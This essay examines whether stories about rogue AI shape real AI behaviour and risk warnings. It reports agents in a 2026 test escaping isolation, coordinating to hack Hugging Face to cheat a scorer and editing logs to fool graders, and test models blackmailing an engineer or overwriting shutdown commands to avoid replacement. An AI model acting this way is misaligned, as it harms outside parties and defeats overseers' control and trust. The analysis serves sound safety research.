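In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that a sentient AI wouldn't want to take over the world. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and say that it doesn't determine what the goal is. People confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate, they argue, because intelligence helped individuals dominate others among our often violent primate ancestors. They add that natural selection gave animals the goals of surviving and reproducing, but AI systems never went through it and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

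The essay supports this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and again the males compete. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They expect people to use AI as a weapon and to lose jobs to it, and both worry them more than an accidental takeover.

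This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a clever machine must be ambitious, but the instrumental convergence argument does not assume ambition. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task if it keeps running and no chance if somebody switches it off. Suppose also that there is an even chance that somebody will switch it off. The system then has a 45 per cent chance of finishing if it leaves the switch alone, and a 90 per cent chance if it disables the switch. So a system that pursues nothing except finishing does better by disabling the switch, even without a survival instinct, whether its task is to cure malaria or to count paperclips. Zador and LeCun call HAL's attack an act of self-preservation, and skluug calls it protecting the mission. By this argument it is both, because HAL has to keep running to complete its mission.

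Zador and LeCun could answer that designers can change the calculation. If the system gets 100 points for finishing and loses more than 45 for disabling the switch, it will leave the switch alone. They write that intelligence can "serve whatever goals we set for it", and give as an example Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Yglesias quotes a standard objection, that a machine obeying this law strictly would have to keep interfering in people's lives to prevent the slightest risks, while one obeying it loosely would need human judgement to know when it applied. The dispute depends on whether designers can reliably give a system the goals they intend, including a penalty that covers every way of tampering.

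The argument is older than the essay. Tunguz, an investor who has written about the Hugging Face break-in, lists Stephen Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) and Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) among the argument's sources. Alex Turner and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021). In a toy example, a system can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we pick its goal at random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to serve that goal best, so staying on is the better choice three times in four. If staying on offers nine outcomes instead of three, it is better nine times in ten.

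Engineers don't choose goals at random, and no real system pursues its goal perfectly. The mathematics gives a reason to expect trouble from a carelessly chosen goal, but it can't show that a particular trained system will resist its operators.

A writer in Nautilus uses the evolutionary argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Evolution selected only for genetic fitness, yet it produced people who use birth control and whose hopes and fears often have nothing to do with fitness. Engineers who reward the behaviour they want could likewise end up with a system whose goals are only loosely related to it. The writer thinks they can prevent this, but only with a fair amount of extra work. The article's title compares AI to *Fantasia* rather than *The Terminator*, presumably because of the scene in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and cannot stop it from flooding the room,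 though it has no malice or ambition.

In 2019 both sides were mostly arguing about systems that did not exist. Researchers can now observe what agents do when given a goal and some freedom. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, explained the July break-in much as Omohundro might have. He said in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that models pursue an assigned goal by any means available unless somebody explicitly trains them not to.

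### The July break-in and other incidents of 2026

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several models could exploit known software vulnerabilities. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to work in isolation from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to the company's own timeline, which Minot Daily News (2026) summarises, the attackers took 17,600 actions in four and a half days without any person directing them. The damage disclosed at first was limited. The intruders reached several credentials and some internal datasets, and Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models.

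The best account of why the agents did this comes from three outside researchers. Two work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. A "motive" here is a reason an agent gave in its text for its actions.

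In a review of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining, 97 mentioned in their reasoning access to the scorer, the program that marks the test, or information about it. This was the main motive for about 60 agents, while about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many of the agents on the message board had received an impossible task by mistake. They had already found a way to cheat, but they expected the scorer to check how they had reached the answer. Hundreds of agents attacked another company to find a way around this check. OpenAI had no such check in place, so the original cheat would have worked.

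This motive is closer to HAL's than to Skynet's, since HAL also puts its assignment ahead of everything else. OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. In August, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents often wrote that the attack lay outside their assignment. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Fortune therefore went too far in July when it said that the AI didn't know it was hacking.

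A few agents held back. One declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. An agent asked the others about emailing a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into granting access). This restraint rarely changed much. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

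The agents also tried to conceal things, mostly from software. At least a fifth showed clear interest in altering records of their own actions, and at least 96 made small test changes. The investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about deceiving people. The films have no real equivalent, since HAL and Skynet have human opponents and the agents were trying to fool an automated grader.

Neither film would lead a viewer to expect that some of the agents would deliberately end their own runs, or risk doing so, to collect information that would help the others cheat. One that had plenty of budget left, but believed it had already spoiled its chance of passing, concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This supports Zador and LeCun, because the agents were very capable hackers but showed no general instinct to survive. The instrumental argument also predicts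 this behavior, since staying on is useful to a system only while it helps with the goal, and this agent had decided it no longer did.

The same argument implies that systems with different tasks will seek the same resources. Of the 100 agents, 66 mentioned shared infrastructure or credentials, which would be useful for almost any of their tasks. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the agents were taking a hacking test, which is about gaining access to computers. A test of poetry or accountancy might not have produced the same result.

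The incident also didn't really test whether agents would resist shutdown. Many agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, so they had no warning to act on. Investigators couldn't establish why they stopped. In some laboratory tests, models have behaved more like HAL, possibly because they had learned from stories about him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents in the Hugging Face incident never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. As a last resort, somebody could have found the machines and turned them off, which Skynet's operators fail to do.

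The transcripts do not settle whether the agents are conscious. When one agent discovered the others, it wrote "OH MY GOD!" This shows that the system describes a discovery in the words an excited person would use, but, as Rao comments, it does not prove that the agent felt excitement.

It is harder to judge how even the contest would be. People often answer warnings about rogue AI by saying that humanity will have plenty of AI on its own side. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, argues that the break-in tested this idea and that the idea "came up short". More than 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board during the attack took part, which is a reason to doubt that AI systems can be relied on to report one another. But these agents had similar tasks and a shared reason to cheat. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that one internal model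 did most of the work and that GPT-5.6 Sol did roughly 5 per cent. Systems another company built to defend a network might behave differently.

These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact what they published, although they say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to read the transcripts, and they had no time to check its classification of motives in detail. Their inquiry stopped at 13 July, but the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that date.

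Anthropic also disclosed three cases of its own in July, and blamed human error involving an evaluation partner. In August the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported that agents had invented online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies during its security tests of the two firms, according to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). Such deception was rare in the Hugging Face transcripts, and it comes closer to what audiences expect of a rogue machine. It still falls far short of the last steps in the threat model. None of these agents gained lasting control over anything, and nobody has reported that any of them tried to harm a person physically.

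### The case against the human handlers

Many experts think it is a mistake to blame the AI, as the machine-rebellion story does. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent was asked to do something and did it, and that its way out "was to cheat, basically". Oli Buckley of Loughborough University told Live Science that people designed a test that measured success by reaching an objective, relaxed some of the security controls, and underestimated how good the model would be at finding an unexpected route. The computer scientist Cal Newport says systems built for ExploitGym are meant to get round internet restrictions and break into servers, so he sees OpenAI's sloppiness as the real issue.

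OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others, before the models reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, was surprised to learn that the company had only just begun to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions rather than each step alone.

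Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks talk of autonomy and intent suits the company because it excuses the company from responsibility and makes its products look extremely powerful. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, objects to the language of agents that "escape from their cages" and blames the people who failed to engineer safe testing conditions. Ahmed (2026) worries that metaphors such as "going rogue" may add to the problem they are supposed to explain.

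Carelessness explains how the agents got out, but not why they kept going after writing that the attack was out of scope. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts that the agent developed no malicious goals of its own. He still thinks "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. OpenAI's own *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". In its technical report, as summarised in CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traces the behaviour back to May and blames a failure of alignment as much as one of security. A company that wanted only to look careful would have had reason to call the behaviour a mistake in the set-up, though Khlaaf could reply that a misaligned model also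 sounds more impressive than a badly built test.

Blaming the handlers does not distinguish the incident from the films, either. In *Terminator 2*, people put Skynet in charge of strategic defence and become alarmed only when it is already learning too fast for them, so they could be blamed too.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the break-in a major warning shot and possibly "the last one we get". Whether that is right depends partly on how much of the trouble came from the test rather than the models. If the test was the whole problem, better isolation and closer monitoring should end such incidents. If the models were also at fault, some agents will leave their assigned limits whenever they find a way out. Researchers could test this by giving agents an impossible task in a sealed copy of a network, leaving an exit unlocked,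 and counting how many stay inside.

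## AI systems that have learned from stories about rogue AI

Language models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, learn from text that includes novels and film summaries about machines that turn on people, along with research papers and online arguments about whether this could really happen. Fiction may therefore influence AI behaviour as well as depict it. For most of the history of computing, stories about rogue computers could not affect how real ones behaved, because programmers wrote the instructions line by line.

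### How a model could learn the part

In February 2026 three Anthropic researchers described a way this could happen (Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*). They credit the idea to many earlier writers. With one later addition from colleagues at the company, it runs as follows:

1. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next words of a document. To predict a story well it has to track what the characters want and believe, so it learns to imitate many characters, fictional AIs among them.
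2. Developers lay out a user's request as one side of a dialogue, and the model writes the other side, which is the part of an AI assistant.
3. In post-training, developers adjust the model to favour helpful and harmless replies. This refines the assistant's character, but it remains a character.
4. When post-training has not covered a situation, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it about how an AI would act. If the situation looks like the start of a story about an AI under threat, the model may continue the story.

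Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares the assistant to Hamlet. We can discuss Hamlet's goals and personality even though he isn't real, and we can discuss the assistant's in the same way.

Training a model on descriptions alone can change what it does. Marks and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The model saw no examples of this, but it answered in German when the researchers told it to respond as Pangolin.

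In a stranger example, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants, and started its reasoning for it with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the phrase with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged that goal. The model had presumably learned about Bostrom's paperclip maximizer from its training data and supplied the goal that a scheming AI is expected to have. Since the researchers introduced the idea of a secret goal, the example is very little evidence about whether Claude has one.

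### The blackmail test

The best-known case of an AI behaving like a computer in a film comes from a 2025 Anthropic test. Fortune (2025) reported that the company placed Claude Opus 4 in an invented firm and gave it access to email. From the messages, the model could learn that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to expose him. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs, and models from other developers sometimes did the same.

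Some of the models' written reasoning follows the argument for instrumental convergence almost exactly. In one version, a model with the goal of serving American interests wrote that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so" and concluded that it had to prevent this. There is no way to tell from the transcript whether the model worked this out or learned it from stories about computers and essays on AI safety, where the same reasoning is common.

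A year later, Anthropic researchers offered an explanation in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They had considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but decided that the main problem was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary conversations that gave it no practice using tools such as email. They suggest that in the blackmail test, Claude treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and fell back on its expectations of AI characters, which it "most likely" learned from science fiction.

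Anthropic said on X that it believed the source of Claude’s blackmail behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports. That description covers more than fiction. The headline of Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, left out the company's uncertainty.

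Some evidence supports this explanation. In a related test, which gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. This fits the idea that post-training had taught the model good conduct for one character without changing its general picture of AI. The researchers also trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail, and misconduct fell. Combining a large set of such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the character it wants the model to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The models in these experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published its study of the behaviour, so the study can't have been in their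 pretraining data.

However, a remedy can work without showing what caused the problem, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Other training helped at least as much without any stories. The most efficient version taught Claude to give thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. To show that science fiction caused the blackmail, researchers would have to remove such stories from a model's pretraining data and see whether its behaviour changed.

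### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came close to doing that in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several language models that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. Each model was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

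The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they replaced about 9 per cent of the text to filter out most discussion of AI, as well as unfriendly non-human characters such as HAL. They trained the remaining models on ordinary text plus a small share of invented documents, in which AIs facing high-stakes choices behaved either badly or well. These documents imitated news articles, research papers, lectures, science fiction and film summaries.

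The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the current AI. The bad option always offered something useful to an AI with its own agenda, such as avoiding shutdown. Random guessing would pick the bad option half the time.

The table gives the share of bad choices on the 2,671 questions whose scenarios the invented documents also covered.

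| What the model read about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Very little | 31% | 31% |
| Extra bad behaviour, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Extra bad behaviour, at the end only | 74% | 46% |
| Extra good behaviour, throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Extra good behaviour, at the end only | 1% | 15% |

The results before post-training mostly support the proposed mechanism. Removing talk of AI lowered the share of bad choices. Adding documents about bad behaviour raised it, although the difference between 45 and 51 per cent means little because both are so close to the rate expected from guessing. Guessing is a much less likely explanation for the 74 per cent. On 1,503 further questions that the invented documents did not cover, bad examples spread throughout training made no difference, while good examples cut the share of bad choices from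 40 per cent to 6 per cent.

After post-training, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. Marks and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that more descriptions of malign AI produce a more malign assistant, but after post-training this was true only when the descriptions came late in pretraining.

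The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of novels and films. The filter removed safety researchers' essays as well as material about HAL, and the invented documents included both science fiction and news. When Tice and colleagues tried teaching good behaviour through stories alone, including *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a loyal AI companion, the stories did much worse than the targeted documents. One possible reason is that most of the text in fiction is plot and scenery. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories, perhaps because theirs narrated a character's reasons for acting well, but they say they don't know why the stories worked.

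These results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the models could not have carried out blackmail. Training cost about $35,000 a model, so the researchers did not repeat each run to measure how much the results vary by chance. The strongest finding is that training on examples of AI behaving well helps. The evidence that bad examples do lasting harm is weaker, and nobody yet knows how much of that harm comes from Hollywood films.

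### Did the test ask for a familiar plot?

Other researchers had objected to the blackmail test before Anthropic explained it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. That work seemed a great success until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

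The critics, who work at the AI Security Institute, think elaborate fictional scenarios can prompt a model in the same way. According to the blackmail study's own supplementary material, the scenario closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The result shows that the model can produce blackmail, but is weak evidence of how often it would do so in a less contrived setting. The critics also doubt that such behaviour shows anything about what a model wants. An actor's convincing performance as a violent gangster doesn't show how he behaves at home.

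One suggested control is to tell a model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between the two, it is doing what many "scheming" models do when they have conflicting instructions, but nobody would call it a threat to humanity. In that case, much of the alarm over the original tests for scheming would come from the story built around them.

The scenario resembles a thriller partly by design. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This has no bearing on whether the model really wrote the threats.

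By 2026 Anthropic's own researchers also said that Claude had read the prompt as the opening of a story, but they still treated the blackmail as a symptom of a much broader alignment failure.

### Harm done in character

An email threatening an engineer does the same damage whether the system that sends it wants to survive or is continuing a story the way such stories usually go. The cues in the test are also fairly ordinary. Companies replace software all the time, and some of their employees have affairs, so an agent with access to a real inbox could come across the same situation by accident. The comparison with an actor fails here, because an actor knows what is part of the play and what is real.

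Summerfield and colleagues anticipated something like this reply. They agree that a model capable of scheming creates a risk even if it has no tendency to scheme. But they think the risk is of a different order, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. They add that scheming is much less worrying if the model is following instructions than if it forms malign goals unprompted.

That answer works when someone has asked for the bad behaviour. In the blackmail test, the scenario pushed the model towards a threat, but Anthropic's accounts do not mention anyone ordering one. The critics' own paper describes a test in which models had to shut down partway through a series of maths problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. The critics would say these models were caught between finishing the problems and stopping, which is probably right. But an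 agent doing office work will often have conflicting instructions, and its employer needs to know which one it will follow.

Whether the behaviour is imitation matters most for choosing a remedy. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on examples in which it had resisted very similar temptations, but this reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they rewrote the examples so that Claude also explained its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. This is roughly what we would expect if training shapes a character, because a character's reasons carry over to new situations better than any single act does.

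### Reading a result that resembles a film

A test result that resembles a film plot is weak evidence that a model has a motive that would persist in other settings. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with a lasting drive to survive would blackmail the engineer in 90 per cent of runs, and that a model merely completing the story would do so in 80 per cent. One case of blackmail would then have a likelihood ratio of 90 to 80, or 1.125, which would raise a prior probability of 10 per cent for the lasting drive to about 11 per cent.

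Researchers could remove the affair and the looming replacement and hide the same choice in a dull task about invoices. The model with the drive might still misbehave 90 per cent of the time, but the storyteller only 10 per cent of the time. Misbehaviour would then be nine times as likely from the model with the drive, and observing it would raise the probability of the drive from 10 per cent to 50. The dull test is much more informative because it gives the storyteller no story to finish. Changing the AI's name is a similar test that is easy to run. Claude Sonnet 4's conduct changed with the name, which counts against a single fixed drive.

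Good behaviour in a film-like test is weak evidence too. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But training on similar scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, and the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Newer models' training data may also have included descriptions of the test.

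Sceptics can no longer treat a behaviour's resemblance to a film plot as evidence that a language model won't behave that way. In 1984 it was reasonable to say that a computer threatening an engineer to avoid replacement happened only in films, because screenwriters' choices had no effect on real machines. Language models, however, have learned from stories about rogue AI. The earlier estimate that resemblance should hardly change the odds assumed that writers had no influence on what happens, and that may be wrong for a model placed in a film-like situation. In that case, resemblance might even make the behaviour somewhat more likely.

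This applies much more to what a model attempts than to whether it succeeds. A model can copy HAL's refusal to be disconnected, but copying doesn't give it control of a spacecraft, so imitation adds little support to the later steps of the usual threat model. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour their account explains, and they think it may become less accurate as post-training gets longer. Developers were already doing post-training on a much larger scale in 2025. A model shaped mainly by rewards for finishing tasks might have little in common with any character in its training data, in which case *2001* would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

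## Checking warnings about AI for plots borrowed from fiction

If language models can learn the behaviour of fictional computers from their training data, the people who warn about AI may have taken their scenarios from stories too, and several critics think they have. Rejecting a warning because it sounds like a film is a mistake, and so is believing in an AI takeover because of a film.

### The charge against those who warn

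Philip Ball makes the broadest version of the charge in an October 2026 essay for *Prospect*, arguing that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by exploiting a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. He thinks that politicians and journalists are poorly equipped to criticise technologists, and that the companies have used this weakness to promote a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, along with a story in which technical progress is inevitable. He says the industry now believes its own myth. In an earlier article, Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith.

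Most of Ball's evidence is about the audience. When Hinton defended Hubinger's figure on *Newsnight*, the interviewer could say little more than "Wow", and Ball thinks years of such stories have taught people to react that way. This may explain why the posts spread so far, but not how Hubinger reached his view. Ball complains that nobody seems curious about where the number came from.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. Ball quotes her regret at "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In the El Español interview *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she says that people who predict doom and people who promise utopia tell the same story, in which all-powerful machines are inevitable and close. That leaves the media to ask only whether the machines will be good or bad. She calls this story fiction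 and thinks its purpose is to sell the product.

Bender has a point about expertise, since someone can know how to train a model without knowing how epidemics spread or how armies guard their warheads. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* agrees with Marcus that most insiders who expect extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting. That is a better reason to discount their testimony than a theory about what they have read, because it applies to particular claims, such as those about pathogens, and not to what they say about how fast models are improving or how well developers control them. A reader's letter answering Ball, in Prospect's *Letters* (2026), says that people shouldn't dismiss warnings simply because some come from inside the industry, and points out that Hinton has left it.

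Michael Vermeer told the Los Angeles Times that extinction forecasts look like the work of qualified forecasters but are better understood as "prophecies", because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. But his own work suggests that some of these assumptions are testable. His 2025 Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, begins with the "sci-fi cliché" of an AI that goes rogue and kills everyone, and asks whether it could happen.

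A RAND report from the same year concluded that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. According to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, the report added that this could change if armed forces brought AI models into the chain of decisions or if a model gained unauthorised access. This claim concerns one step of the scenario, and later events could show that it is wrong.

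### What a debunking argument can prove

A debunking argument holds that a belief deserves less trust because its cause has no connection with whether it is true. If researchers fear AI only because they grew up with *The Terminator*, their fear is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

Suppose a reader gives the core claim a 5 per cent chance of being true (odds of 1 to 19) and then hears an expert's warning. Suppose also, with invented figures, that such an expert would give the warning 60 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14 per cent.

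The reader then discovers that the expert took the whole idea from a novel and would have given the same warning whether or not the claim was true. The likelihood ratio is now 1, so the estimate returns to 5 per cent. The warning is no evidence either way, and the reader would need evidence against the claim to go below 5 per cent.

In practice, nobody knows which kind of expert is speaking. Suppose half of them have studied the danger and warn at the rates above, while the other half repeat a plot and warn 40 per cent of the time whether or not the claim is true. A warning from an unknown expert is then 50 per cent likely if the claim is true and 30 per cent likely if it is false, a ratio of 1.67, which raises the estimate from 5 to about 8 per cent. Suppose also that all the plot-repeaters' warnings and half of the others sound like a film. For a warning that does, the ratio falls to 1.4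 and the estimate to about 7 per cent. Resemblance to fiction makes the testimony weaker evidence for the claim, but cannot make it evidence against the claim.

The argument weakens the evidence from a group of experts more than the evidence from one. Ten independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a probability of 5 per cent to over 99.9 per cent. If all ten experts took their view from the same few books, their warnings would count as one, and the estimate would rise only to 14 per cent. AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same few companies, so their warnings are clearly not independent, even if none of them has read any fiction. Hundreds of signatures on a statement about extinction are therefore much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate judgements.

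A sceptic who thinks AI risk is silly because of *The Terminator* would think so whether or not the danger was real, so that opinion also has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way.

### Did researchers get their views from fiction?

There is little evidence about whether particular researchers got their views from fiction. Neither Ball nor Bender traces a named person's view to a story. Bender says we never see the stories engineers tell themselves while they build these systems, which is a reason to be curious about those stories but not evidence that they shaped anyone's views.

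The clearest case is one Yudkowsky reports about himself in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. In a discussion about machines that improve their own intelligence, someone remarked that Vernor Vinge didn't seem to think brain-computer interfaces would make people much cleverer. The evidence was Tunç Blumenthal, who is the most advanced of the time travellers in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. He then realised that Tunç's condition wasn't evidence of anything, because Tunç is fictional.

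Both speakers had treated a novel as a record of how the technology performs, and neither noticed that the events they were arguing about never happened. Yudkowsky deliberately left a similar, smaller slip in the published essay. He wrote that some people defend their use of *The Matrix* as an "example", then later pointed out that it is not an example of anything. He thinks people make the same mistake when they have watched *Star Trek* and assume that anyone with a computer in their head would be as cold as the Borg, the show's half-machine villains.

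The episode shows that fiction can influence the reasoning of someone who is on guard against it. But it concerned brain implants and doesn't show that Yudkowsky's fear of AI came from Vinge.

In a 1951 talk, the mathematician Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He also gave reasons, including that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Even if *Erewhon* gave Turing the idea, a listener who had never heard of the book could still judge those reasons. Showing that a belief came from a story discredits it only if nothing else supports the belief.

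One way to check whether a belief rests on more than a story is to see how its holders argue without one. Scott Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of an AI takeover, but in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* he makes his case without a story. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, had objected that people who expect doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that grows from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine, when any real system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replies that each generation of GPT models has been better than the last at almost everything. He cites a study in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores across different tests. He says that progress will level off eventually, but that nobody has a good reason to think it will do so just below human ability.

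The argument that AI could become more capable than people, because we have no reason to expect a ceiling just below human ability, doesn't come from films. Its weakness is that the ceiling may still not be far above human ability. The argument also doesn't show that more capable AI would act against human interests, which is the part films dramatise.

### Signs of a borrowed plot

Audiences want a character to follow, a scene in which the danger begins, a decisive choice, some doubt about who will win, and an eventful ending. A forecast doesn't need any of these, so a warning about AI that has all of them may have been shaped by fiction, as we would expect from Bostrom's good-story bias.

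The table applies these signs to two well-known narratives. One is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. The other is the story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

| Sign of a borrowed plot | *AI 2027* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| One named AI with a motive we recognise | Partly. One company builds a line of named systems, but its staff can't tell what the systems want | Partly. The AI has a name, Sable, but its goals are unlike a person's |
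| Sudden awakening | No. Research speeds up in stages | Nearly. Sable starts planning against its makers during one long run |
| Decisive moment | Yes. The two endings divide over whether to slow down | Less so. People miss the moments when they could have stopped it |
| Close contest | Yes, between American and Chinese developers | No. People hardly fight back |
| No dull outcomes | Dull at first, but not in either ending | None |

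*AI 2027* does not copy the plot of *The Terminator*. It ties its early events to measurable quantities. By early 2026, AI assistants in the story help the leading company improve its algorithms 50% faster than it would without them, and a year later the next system triples the pace. The early agents are expensive and bungle simple tasks, which are unusual details for a thriller. The company, called OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one, writes rules for its models but has no way to check that training has made the models follow them.

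The later part of AI 2027 looks more like a plot. During 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task. AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. A five-year version, with half a dozen evenly matched companies and governments arguing over standards, would be harder to tell as a story. Neither ending covers the possibility that progress stalls.

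Signs like these are evidence of how a scenario was written, but they don't show that it is false. Real events can have a decisive moment, and a writer may name an AI just to make the text easier to read. The signs are most useful for finding the parts of a scenario that need their own argument.

### Why the authors chose to tell a story

In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the project, tells the journalist Jasmine Sun that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, while *AI 2027* was his team's best guess at what would happen. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from over 100 readers. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more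 engaging only after this work was done.

They give several reasons for telling a story. Claims about the future are often too vague to check, and dated, detailed predictions let people see later who was right. Writing out every step also turns up questions that a general argument would miss. Kokotajlo's favourite example is the effect of lie detectors, which nobody on the team had thought of before an exercise in which players asked their very capable AIs to build reliable ones. Two hostile governments could then check each other's promises, so a treaty became possible. But a president could also test his own officials' loyalty, and the results led to a coup and a countercoup.

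Kokotajlo also has a forecasting record, which a film does not. In 2021 he wrote a scenario for the following five years that grew out of a workshop run by the research group AI Impacts. Some people there wrote dated forecasts, as he did, while others wrote ordinary fiction about a day in somebody's life. His team's own assessment, in *AI 2027*, is that his scenario got many things wrong but foresaw restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

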